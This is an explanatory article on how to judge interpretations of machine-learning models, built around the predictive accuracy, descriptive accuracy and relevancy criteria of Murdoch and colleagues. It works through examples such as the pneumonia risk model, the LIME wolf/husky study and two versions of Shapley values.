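# Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy as criteria for judging interpretations of machine-learning models

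## What it means to interpret a model, and where the three criteria come from

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with getting information out of a model beyond its predictions. A model is a function that a computer fits to data. It turns an input, such as a patient's medical record, into an output, such as a probability of death or a passage of text. Training adjusts numbers in the function, called parameters, until its outputs agree closely with known examples. In some models the parameters are easy to read. A linear model that estimates blood pressure might have one weight for age and another for body mass, and each weight is the amount the estimate changes when that quantity rises by one unit. A neural network passes its input through many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single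 parameter about why the network gave a particular answer.

An interpretation is information extracted from a model about relationships in the data or relationships that the model has learned. Often it is a set of scores that give each input feature's contribution to the output. It can also be a short list of if–then rules, a heatmap over a photograph that marks the regions that mattered, a sentence in ordinary language, or an equation. Some methods return past cases that resemble the present one.

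The usual way to grade a model uses only its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reasoned that people who still want an interpretation of a model that predicts well must care about something the grade doesn't measure. An employer who uses an algorithm for hiring wants productive staff, but also wants the decisions to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training optimizes. Conditions can also change once the model is in use. Lipton's example is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because the records showed that more of them had survived after hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn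 the care that produced this pattern. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern held there too.

### The 2019 paper and its three criteria

By the time Lipton wrote, researchers were calling many models interpretable without saying what they meant. He concluded that the word had "no formal technical meaning". A House of Lords review of AI ran into the same problem in 2017. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) recounts that the review found its expert witnesses using the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably.

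In January 2019, W. James Murdoch, Chandan Singh, Karl Kumbier, Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu posted *Interpretable machine learning*, which tried to supply a common vocabulary. They complained that the label "interpretation" covered such different outputs that nobody could tell what the methods had in common, or how to choose one for a given problem and audience. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a revised version that October as *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*.

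The three criteria make up the PDR framework (predictive, descriptive, relevant) for judging interpretations. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. Error can enter when the model approximates the data, which predictive accuracy measures, and again when the interpretation approximates the model, which descriptive accuracy measures.

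*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, reports that there is still no consensus on the exact definitions of interpretability and explainability, and uses the terms interchangeably. Murdoch and colleagues had already treated explainable, intelligible and transparent machine learning as other names for interpretable machine learning.

### Where the criteria enter an analysis

Murdoch and colleagues place interpretation inside what they call the data-science life cycle, a deliberately general account of how an analysis proceeds. One of their examples, a study of brain cells by Abbasi-Asl and colleagues, covers the whole cycle.

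The cycle begins with a problem, an audience and data. Here, the problem was to find which visual patterns excite individual cells in area V4, a part of the visual system, and the audience was chiefly neuroscientists. The researchers collected data by showing images to macaque monkeys and recording how the cells responded. Relevancy matters at this stage, before any model exists, because the problem and the audience determine what kind of answer would be useful. An engineer checking a product and a doctor treating one patient would want different things from the same model. Flaws in the data can also arise at this stage. If the sample differs from the population of interest, the model and every interpretation of it will reflect that difference.

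Next, in the modeling stage, the analyst cleans the data, chooses the features and fits one or more models. Predictive accuracy applies at this stage. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues trained neural networks to predict each cell's response to an image. The networks predicted well, but a neuroscientist could not tell from their accuracy alone what a cell responds to.

The third stage is post hoc analysis, in which the analyst examines the fitted model. The researchers' method, DeepTune, searches for the input image that maximizes the network's predicted response. Because the network is a model of the cell, the resulting image is a guess at what the cell responds to most strongly. Descriptive accuracy matters here because an image that misrepresents the network can't be relied on to describe the cell.

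The analyst stops if the answers are good enough, and otherwise changes the problem, the data or the model and repeats the process.

### Model-based and post hoc interpretability

Murdoch and colleagues divide methods mainly by the stage of the life cycle at which the analyst obtains the interpretation. Model-based interpretability means building a model simple or structured enough for people to understand directly. Their example is a model of stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which Letham and colleagues fitted to the records of 12,586 people. It consists of seven if–then statements that a doctor can work through by hand. The first gives patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body a 58.9% risk of a stroke within a year. Patients who do not meet that condition pass to the next statement, and so on until the last two, which assign 4.6% to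 those aged 70 or under and 8.7% to everyone left. The pneumonia model was larger, with 46 features and 14,199 patients, but its designers had built it as a sum of separate terms and could plot each one as a curve or a heatmap. They noticed from these plots what it had learned about asthma.

Post hoc interpretation methods, such as DeepTune, extract information about what a trained model has learned without changing the model. The model may be far too complicated to read. Its predictive accuracy is already fixed, so the analyst can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

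Lipton had drawn a similar distinction between transparency and post hoc explanation, and warned that it was not absolute. He also argued that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Murdoch and colleagues likewise note that trees and rule lists are no longer easy to simulate in one's head once they grow large. Whether "model-based" applies therefore depends on the particular model and its readers, not just on the type of model.

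### Relationships in the data and relationships in the model

In January, Murdoch and colleagues defined interpretable machine learning as the use of machine-learning models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". In the version published in October, they changed the definition to the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model".

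Taken strictly, the January wording covers only discoveries about the world, where people use a model to learn about things like genes, brain cells or disease. But people also interpret models to check them. Datta, Sen and Zick devised a score for how much each input contributes to a prediction, and used it to report on "Mr. Z", whom a classifier had marked as likely to be arrested. Race had the largest score, and Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the classifier was discriminating by race. That finding is about the classifier, and would hold even if the classifier predicted arrests badly or the pattern it had learned existed only in its training data.

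The January version already included this case, although its definition did not cover it. The added words extend the definition to audits. They also mean that the same output can support different claims, so analysts have to specify which one they are making. "Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia" was true of Caruana's model and, as a statistical pattern, of the hospital records, but it was false as a statement about the disease.

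### Stability as a precondition

Both versions also require results to be stable, meaning that they persist under reasonable changes to the data, the model or the analysis. Murdoch and colleagues hold that one should not interpret parts of a model that fail this test. The stroke rules, for example, can change considerably when someone retrains the model. A doctor who wants to understand the list a hospital uses can ignore this, but a researcher who wants to learn about strokes cannot, because slightly different records might have produced a different list. To address the same problem with their pictures, Abbasi-Asl and colleagues fitted 18 different models and searched for an image that drew a high response from all of them.

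*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019), a companion paper from the same month, turned the principle into a procedure. The result of interest is T(D, λ), where D is the dataset and λ is the model or algorithm. The analyst collects reasonable alternatives to both D and λ, and discards any model whose prediction error exceeds a chosen threshold. The analyst then computes T for each remaining model on each version of the data and summarizes the spread. If T is the set of variables that a model selects, for instance, a suitable summary is the share of runs in which each variable appears. Models must therefore meet a standard of predictive accuracy before they are used to judge whether a result is stable.

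Yu and Kumbier grant that what counts as "reasonable" depends on who is judging. But they argue that a conventional confidence interval also rests on a judgement, the choice of a probability model, which analysts seldom defend. They ask analysts to justify their choice of alternatives in writing, so that others can dispute it.

Such choices can change results considerably. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) compared 19 versions of a medical dataset on more than 43,000 children with head injuries. Each version was cleaned by a different graduate student, and all the students had the same instructions and the same advice from a doctor. Some kept less than a fifth of the features, and others dropped nearly a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu applied one fixed rule for ordering brain scans to every version. The false negative rate, or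 how often the rule misses a serious injury, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. They also drew 100 random resamples of each student's data, the standard way to gauge statistical uncertainty, and found a spread of the same order. The variance between students was larger than the variance within any one student's resamples, though a few outliers account for part of that. The comparison covers one dataset and one class, and it concerns error rates, so it bears on interpretations only indirectly.

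*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) provides a more direct test in a large study of methods that describe a model's general behaviour on tabular data. It made small random changes to the data or the algorithms and checked whether the interpretations held. Popular methods were often unstable, and notably less stable than the same models' predictions. The study also found no association between how accurately a model predicted and how stable its interpretation was, so a good test score is a poor reason to trust a ranking of important features. Stability isn't a sufficient reason either, because a method that produced the same heatmap for every model would be perfectly stable but useless for understanding any of them.

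### Interpretation and causal inference

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether changing one variable would change another. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish it from interpretable machine learning, and here too they revised their wording. In January they wrote that interpretable machine learning is generally used to describe non-causal relationships. In October they wrote that the relationships it describes may or may not be causal, and that its techniques cannot verify which. The later wording is better. Smoking causes lung cancer, and a model trained on health records may well pick up the link, but nothing in the model distinguishes it from the link between asthma and survival.

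Murdoch and colleagues use the lawsuit over race in Harvard admissions as a cautionary example. The university's research office had fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to applicants' profiles. The coefficient for being Asian and not from a low-income family was −0.418, with a p-value below 0.001, which suggested a strong negative association with admission. The plaintiffs' expert built on that analysis, while Harvard's expert found that the effect was no longer significant after accounting for certain other variables. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed, because a significant coefficient establishes an association at best.

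The restriction affects claims about the world most, because nobody can rerun a year of admissions with one fact about each applicant changed. Anyone with access to a trained model, however, can experiment on it by changing one input, running it again and seeing whether the output changes.

Yu and Kumbier treat interpretation as a way to suggest which claims about the world to test. They and their collaborators used a modified random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to look for pairs of biomolecules that act together in regulating genes. Published physical experiments had already confirmed 80% of the pairs it identified. Because this checks the method only against known results, it doesn't show how well the method would work on interactions nobody has studied yet. Yu and Kumbier take the result as a reason to hope that accurate and stable models will help researchers find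 experiments worth running, but they say such models do not replace the experiments.

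## Predictive accuracy and whether a model is worth interpreting

Predictive accuracy is used as a criterion because researchers interpret models to learn about the world, for example which genes act together or what raises a patient's risk, but an interpretation draws only on the model. If the model fits the world badly, even an interpretation that describes it perfectly will pass on its mistakes. Murdoch and colleagues write that information from a model that has learned a poor approximation is "unlikely to be accurate".

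Either premise can be false. An audit, as in the case of Mr. Z, concerns only the classifier, and a researcher may have another source of evidence. Murdoch and colleagues accept that interpretations of a less accurate model can still be useful, but in that case they want an outside check, such as an additional experiment.

### What counts as a good fit

Analysts usually measure a model's fit by its accuracy on a test set, a group of examples kept out of training. Murdoch and colleagues require the test set to resemble the population of interest, since a model that works for patients at one hospital may not work at another.

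Choosing which model to interpret by test-set accuracy alone can favor the model that does worse on new data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained two classifiers on newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One learned from the original posts, in which headers and authors' names often gave away the answer. For the other, the researchers first removed many of these clues by hand. On the test set from the same collection, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3%, not far above guessing, and the second 69.0%.

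Average accuracy can also hide errors in one part of the population. For example, a model that is right for 95% of 900 patients and for half of another 100 scores 90.5% overall, although its predictions for the smaller group may be worthless. Murdoch and colleagues therefore ask analysts to check how errors are distributed, for instance whether one class has a much higher error rate. They also require predictive accuracy to be stable, meaning that it should stay about the same when the model is retrained on slightly less data.

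A good model can still have a low test score. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that the inputs may not determine the outcome. Even the best possible model then makes errors, and the finding that the inputs carry little information about the outcome can itself be scientifically interesting. A test score is therefore only an indirect measure of how well a model fits the relationships in the data.

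### Two errors that can cancel

The model's error and the interpretation's error can combine. Suppose that one extra unit of fertilizer raises a crop's yield by 2.0 units, but a model has learned an effect of 0.5 and an interpretation method reports 1.9. The reported effect is only 0.1 below the true effect on the crop, but 1.4 above the effect the model learned.

Write w for the effect in the world, m for the effect in the model and e for the effect in the explanation. The triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, gives

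|e − w| ≤ |e − m| + |m − w|.

The first term on the right is the descriptive error and the second is the model's error. If both are small, the explanation has to be close to the truth about the world, which is why Murdoch and colleagues advise maximizing both accuracies. But the inequality gives only an upper bound on the explanation's error. Here the bound is 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9, while the actual error is 0.1, because the model is too low by 1.5 and the method overshoots the model by 1.4. A method that described the model perfectly would report 0.5, which is 1.5 away from the truth about the crop.

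The same rule, with the letters rearranged, applies to a common way of checking explanations, which is to ask whether experts agree with them:

|e − m| ≤ |e − w| + |w − m|.

An agronomist who knew the real effect would approve of 1.9 and reject 0.5, even though 0.5 correctly describes the model. If the model is exactly right, w and m are equal, the last term is zero, and an explanation's distance from the world equals its distance from the model. If the model is wrong by 1.5, an explanation that matches the world perfectly misdescribes the model by 1.5. Agreement with experts therefore tests descriptive accuracy only when there is separate reason to think that both the model and the experts are right.

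### From the model to the world

Freiesleben and colleagues work out when researchers can infer something about the world from a statement about a model. In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something. For example, a parameter might represent a mass or a growth rate. The weights of a neural network have no such counterparts, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the whole network as the representation and extracting from it the answer to a question the researcher has fixed beforehand.

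The researcher must first check that the best possible predictor could answer the question, because if it couldn't, a trained approximation of it can't either. The best predictor depends on the error measure used in training. With squared error, for example, it predicts the average outcome among cases with the given inputs.

In their example, an imaginary researcher named Laura uses real records from Portuguese schools to study how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. A linear model with one input has an easily interpreted coefficient of 0.77 points in mathematics for each point in Portuguese, but its mean squared error is 16.0. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces this to 8.9, but no single weight represents the effect of the Portuguese grade. Laura therefore averages the network's predictions over the pupils at each Portuguese grade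 and plots the result. The curve shows a strong relationship only for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20.

Two errors separate this curve from the truth. The model error is the difference between the trained network's curve and the curve that the best possible predictor would give. The estimation error arises because Laura can average over only a limited number of pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both errors by resampling the data and retraining, and find that most of the uncertainty comes from the model. Their confidence bands are narrow in the middle of the scale and wide at the ends, where there are few pupils. The bands that include model error assume that, over many training sets, the algorithm would on average arrive at the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption, and the bands will not show a mistake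 that the algorithm makes every time.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, deal with this kind of shared mistake. They study scores that measure a feature's importance by how much prediction worsens without it. Such scores depend on R(f*), the average error of the best possible predictor f*, which the analyst has to estimate with a trained model f. The error of that estimate is

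R(f) − R(f*), plus a sampling term that shrinks like 1/√n,

where n is the amount of data. The difference R(f) − R(f*) is the excess risk, the part of the model's error that a better model could have avoided. Paillard and colleagues argue that in flexible models such as neural networks it shrinks more slowly than the sampling term, and so dominates.

Analysts who worry about relying on one model often compute importance scores for many models and average them. This reduces random variation but leaves the models' average excess risk unchanged. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions first and interpreting the combined model, which for the usual measures of error has an excess risk no higher than that average. Their experiments on standard benchmarks and on protein data from the UK Biobank support the recommendation. Excess risk is also closer than a test score to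 what predictive accuracy is supposed to capture, though it can't be computed exactly on real data because f* is unknown.

### Whether more accurate models give better interpretations

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, studied how predictive accuracy affects descriptive accuracy. They took 25 datasets for yes-or-no classification and set aside 30% of each for testing. To lower predictive accuracy, they trained models on smaller and smaller fractions of the rest. They ran 200 trials per dataset on random resamples, refitting the models and ranking the features by importance each time. They compared eight pairings of a model with a ranking method, including SHAP, which credits each feature with its average contribution across combinations of the other features.

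Liu and Udell scored the consistency of the rankings in two ways. One score is the share of runs that return the most common top three features. The other compares the top ten features in every pair of runs and penalizes disagreements near the top more heavily. They grouped the results by F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, into low (0.5 to 0.65), medium (0.65 to 0.8) and high (0.8 and above). Both consistency scores rose with accuracy. In the low group, SHAP applied to XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, gave the most consistent rankings. In the high group, the plain coefficients of a logistic regression did best at ranking features for the model as a whole.

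These scores measure agreement between reruns, although Liu and Udell present them as measures of descriptive accuracy. A method that returned the same wrong features every time would score perfectly. Their first score is an upper limit on the chance of finding the true top three features, because if the most common answer appears in 30% of runs, at most 30% of runs can be right. A low score is therefore informative, but a score of 90% does not guarantee that any run is right. Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret, since every run trains a new model and each explanation may be correct about its own model. Because Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by removing data, they cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of a small sample.

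*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* compared methods at whatever accuracy they reached and found no association between accuracy and stability. The two were significantly related on only two datasets, and on one of those the relationship came from neural networks that scored almost zero on both. The two studies are compatible. Training a model on too little data may well make its rankings erratic, but among models with enough data, the more accurate one does not necessarily have the more stable ranking.

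Checking whether the rankings are right requires knowing the answer in advance. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they chose, and trained models with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90. They then checked whether explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's real effect. Each increase of 0.05 in accuracy went with an average gain of 0.104 in SHAP's score for direction, where 1 is perfect, but even the best models produced badly wrong explanations on some datasets.

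Equally accurate models can use different features, especially when features are correlated and one can stand in for another. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another. On one dataset with 20 features, one of these models ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh. They concluded that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for learning about the data from an explanation. They also found that explanations were more likely to be wrong where equally good models' explanations disagreed, so disagreement is a useful warning sign.

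"Necessary" is a little too strong. In the fertilizer example, a bad model and a bad method produced nearly the right number, though nobody could have relied on it. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), a benchmark on the Feynman data set, likewise found that most methods could still return reasonable explanations of imperfect models, although the explanations improved as the models did. Better prediction also doesn't remove the descriptive error. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) reports that in better models, explanations from two gradient-based methods followed predictions more closely, but more of the information in them also came from something other than the prediction.

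*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) interprets the best of five models in its main text and publishes the same analysis for the other four. Communication was the most important feature for predicting the outcome in all five models, but they ranked the remaining features differently. The finding about communication is therefore better supported than the findings about the other features.

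### A pattern that was true of the records

The pneumonia model of Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, passes the usual test and would still have misled a hospital. Written out, the sum of terms with which it predicted death within 60 days is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of a pair of features.

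The term that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma reflected a real pattern in the records, so Freiesleben and colleagues' best possible predictor, given the same features, would have lowered it too. But a hospital deciding whom to treat first needs to know how likely a patient is to die without the aggressive care these patients had received. This is a causal question, and Freiesleben and colleagues stress that answering such questions requires data from interventions or strong, untestable assumptions.

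The model seems to fail the criterion after all, because the test data did not resemble the population of interest, namely patients whose care would depend on the model. But seeing this requires knowing how the hospitals had treated these patients. The problem came to light because people had that medical knowledge and could read the model. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, an abstract for a talk, says that surprising patterns in the pneumonia data had earlier kept complex models out of use, and that a modular model lets people recognize and remove such patterns. Removing the asthma term would probably make the model slightly worse at predicting the old records, but safer to use.

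### A bad model worth interpreting

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an existing image-recognition network. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

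They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input.

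| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Still, the increase from 12 to 25 is large, and it concerns a model that is unsuitable for learning about wolves. Whether the claim "this classifier relies on snow" is true depends only on descriptive accuracy.

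### When accuracy is a requirement

Freiesleben and colleagues call the two purposes scientific inference and model audit. In scientific inference, the researcher trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. This requires good predictive accuracy and a question that the data can answer. In a model audit, the auditor checks the model against an existing standard, such as the law or known facts about wolves. The auditor only needs to report predictive accuracy alongside the interpretation, to warn readers not to take a description of the model as a description of the world.

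Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the data. Wang and colleagues found this mistake in about 42.5% of the 181 papers they reviewed, which used SHAP or LIME and came mostly from business research. They recommend using such explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

An audit can also make later inference possible. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of the worse newsgroup classifier to online workers with no training in machine learning, and asked them to mark words it should not use. Each worker spent about 3.6 minutes a round. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. A rule against interpreting inaccurate models would have prevented this repair.

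## Descriptive accuracy and whether an interpretation matches the model

Descriptive accuracy measures how well an interpretation matches the model. Murdoch and colleagues consider a method descriptively accurate to the extent that it "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine-learning models". The workers could repair the newsgroup classifier because the explanations they saw included words that it really used.

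The definition applies to a method, so one correct heatmap is weak evidence of descriptive accuracy, because the same method may misdescribe the model on the next photograph. The word "objectively" separates descriptive accuracy from relevancy, since whether a heatmap matches the model doesn't depend on whether doctors find it clear or satisfying. An objective standard may not exist for every kind of explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, treats it as an open question whether explanations of those mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

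An interpretation that captures what a model has learned should be true and leave out nothing important. "This classifier relies on snow" could be true of the husky classifier but omit a second clue the model uses. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the simple information in any current form of interpretation and what the model has learned, so descriptive accuracy is a matter of degree.

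"Relationships learned" is the hardest part of the definition. It might mean the model's outputs on cases like those in the training data, its outputs on any input, or the internal steps it uses to compute them. Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still compute it differently, so an interpretation can be accurate in one of these senses but not in another.

### Why there is usually no answer key

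An analyst measures predictive accuracy by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, but there is no such record for checking an interpretation. The analyst has all of the model's parameters, but no correct translation of them into the form the method produces, such as ten importance scores. Small models avoid this problem because people can read them directly. A doctor who has read the seven stroke rules has read the whole model, and Murdoch and colleagues credit models of this kind with very high descriptive accuracy. Nobody can read a network with millions of weights in the same way and check the ten scores against it.

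Liu and Udell borrow a distinction from ISO 5725, an international standard on measurement accuracy. The standard divides accuracy into trueness, which is closeness to the correct value, and precision, which is agreement between repeated measurements. An analyst can estimate the precision of a feature ranking by rerunning the analysis, but estimating its trueness requires the correct ranking, which is unknown.

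When researchers have no known correct interpretation to compare against, they often present a few interpretations that look reasonable. Murdoch and colleagues criticize these examples as "cherry-picked" and such evaluations as "limited and unfalsifiable". A few chosen examples don't show how the method performs on the rest of the dataset, and nobody has said in advance what result would count against it. If a heatmap looks strange, the method's inventor can blame the model or leave the heatmap out. Looking reasonable is also the wrong test when the model is flawed, as in the fertilizer example.

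The complaint still applies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and no family meets all three. Attention-based explanations, which use the weights a language model places on different parts of its input, meet none of them. Several of the other grades are only "maybe".

### Two inputs that are always equal

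The question of what a model learned can have two correct answers, even when the model is a one-line formula. Suppose a model has two inputs and uses only the first, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and have a mean of 0. When both inputs are 1, the model predicts 1, which is 1 above its average prediction, and an attribution method has to divide that difference between the inputs.

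A popular way to divide it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the winnings of a team. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the winnings rise on joining. The Shapley value is a member's average credit over all possible orders of joining. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

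φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)].

Here M is the number of features, R ranges over the M! possible orders of those features, and S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in order R. The function v gives the value of a set of features S, which for a model is usually the average prediction when an analyst knows only the features in S. SHAP, which several of the studies above use, is based on this formula.

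"Average prediction" can mean two things. Suppose the analyst knows only that the second input is 1 and has to fill in the first. The analyst can draw values of the first input from the whole dataset, which breaks the correlation and gives an average of 0. Chen and colleagues call this version interventional. In the observational, or conditional, version, the analyst uses only values that occur together with a second input of 1. Those are all 1, so the average is 1.

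| Inputs the analyst knows | v, breaking the correlation | v, respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the analyst breaks the correlation, the second input adds nothing whether it joins first or last, so the attributions are (1, 0). If the analyst keeps it, whichever input joins first accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Each input joins first in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

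Both calculations are correct. The interventional scores, (1, 0), match the model's formula. The observational scores, (0.5, 0.5), give half the credit to an input that the model ignores, but they correctly reflect that an observer can work out the prediction from either input alone. A model that used only the second input, or the average of the two, would make the same predictions on these data and would also get (0.5, 0.5). The observational scores therefore describe the model's predictions on data of this kind rather than the formula that produces them. We have to decide which of the two the scores should describe before we can judge their accuracy.

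### True to the model or true to the data

By 2020 each version had critics, whose arguments Chen and colleagues set out. Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, objected that observational values can give importance to features the model doesn't use. To prevent this, Sundararajan and Najmi proposed the Dummy axiom, which requires a feature to get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Frye and colleagues objected to interventional values because calculating them means running the model on impossible inputs. In the example above, the analyst has to run the model with the first input at 0 and the second at 1, a combination that never happens. Kumar and colleagues considered having two versions an irreconcilable problem for the whole approach. Chen and colleagues argued that each version is right for some purposes.

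They first showed the difference on health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. For a linear model, the interventional value is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the mean. Body mass index has no weight in this model, so it gets zero. The observational values gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them. Taken as a description of the formula, this is an error. But Chen and colleagues point out a use for it. A lender might remove a sensitive feature from a model that still depends on it indirectly through correlated features, and observational values can expose that dependence.

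Their next example is a loan applicant who has been refused and wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature of a linear model to its mean lowers the model's score by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional value.

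In the last example, the model is used only to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the observational values gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Interventional values recovered about as many when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

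The gene experiment tested observational values against the simulated biology, so it does not show that they have higher descriptive accuracy. The Lasso does not use a gene it dropped, even if that gene matters in the simulated biology. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend being true to the model for most applications, where the goal is to explain the model.

Researchers still disagree about when to use interventional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend them for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, take the opposite view, because unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. One proposed compromise calculates interventional values but restricts them to realistic combinations of features. Sundararajan and Najmi counted four different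 quantities called Shapley values, so readers cannot tell what was measured when a report gives "Shapley values" without naming the version.

### When the inputs matter only together

Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each bit is an independent coin flip and that a model has learned the rule perfectly. The model's average output is 0.5 whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and the same holds for the second bit, so a chart of each input's average effect consists of two flat lines. The linear formula c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ that best fits the model has a₁ = a₂ = 0 and c = 0.5. Both summaries show no effect for either bit, although the two bits together determine the output.

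Shapley values do better on a single case, but they still don't show the rule. For the input (1, 0) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Knowing one bit doesn't change the average, so whichever bit is added second gets the whole 0.5, and each bit gets 0.25 when averaged over both orders. For the input (1, 1) each gets −0.25, so averaging the first bit's scores over all cases in which it is 1 gives zero again. Starting from (1, 0), flipping one bit lowers the output to 0, while flipping both leaves it at 1. Someone who read (0.25, 0.25) as two separate contributions would wrongly expect flipping both bits to lower the output more than flipping one.

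Murdoch and colleagues list this as a limitation of importance scores and point to methods that report interactions explicitly. The scores are correct by their own definition, but a list with one number for each input cannot represent an interaction between two inputs.

### Simulated data with a known rule

Murdoch and colleagues call simulation studies a "partial solution" to the problem of having no known correct interpretation to check against. The researcher generates a large amount of data from a simple rule, trains a model on it until the model predicts new cases almost perfectly, and then checks whether the interpretation method recovers the rule. Such a test can show that a method fails, unlike a few chosen pictures. Developers of methods for detecting interactions have trained neural networks on data with interactions built in and counted how many their methods found.

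Good prediction doesn't prove that a model uses the researcher's rule. Suppose the rule is y = x₁ and the two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. A model that uses only x₂ will predict perfectly. If interpretations are tested by comparing them with the rule, one that correctly reports that the model uses only x₂ will fail, and one that wrongly reports that it uses only x₁ will pass. Murdoch and colleagues claim only that a near-perfect model has probably recovered some aspects of the process that generated the data.

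The danger is smallest when the inputs vary independently and the test covers every combination. A model that gives the correct output for all four exclusive-or inputs must compute exclusive-or, whatever its internal steps. The danger is greater when features are correlated, as they usually are in a simulation that resembles real data.

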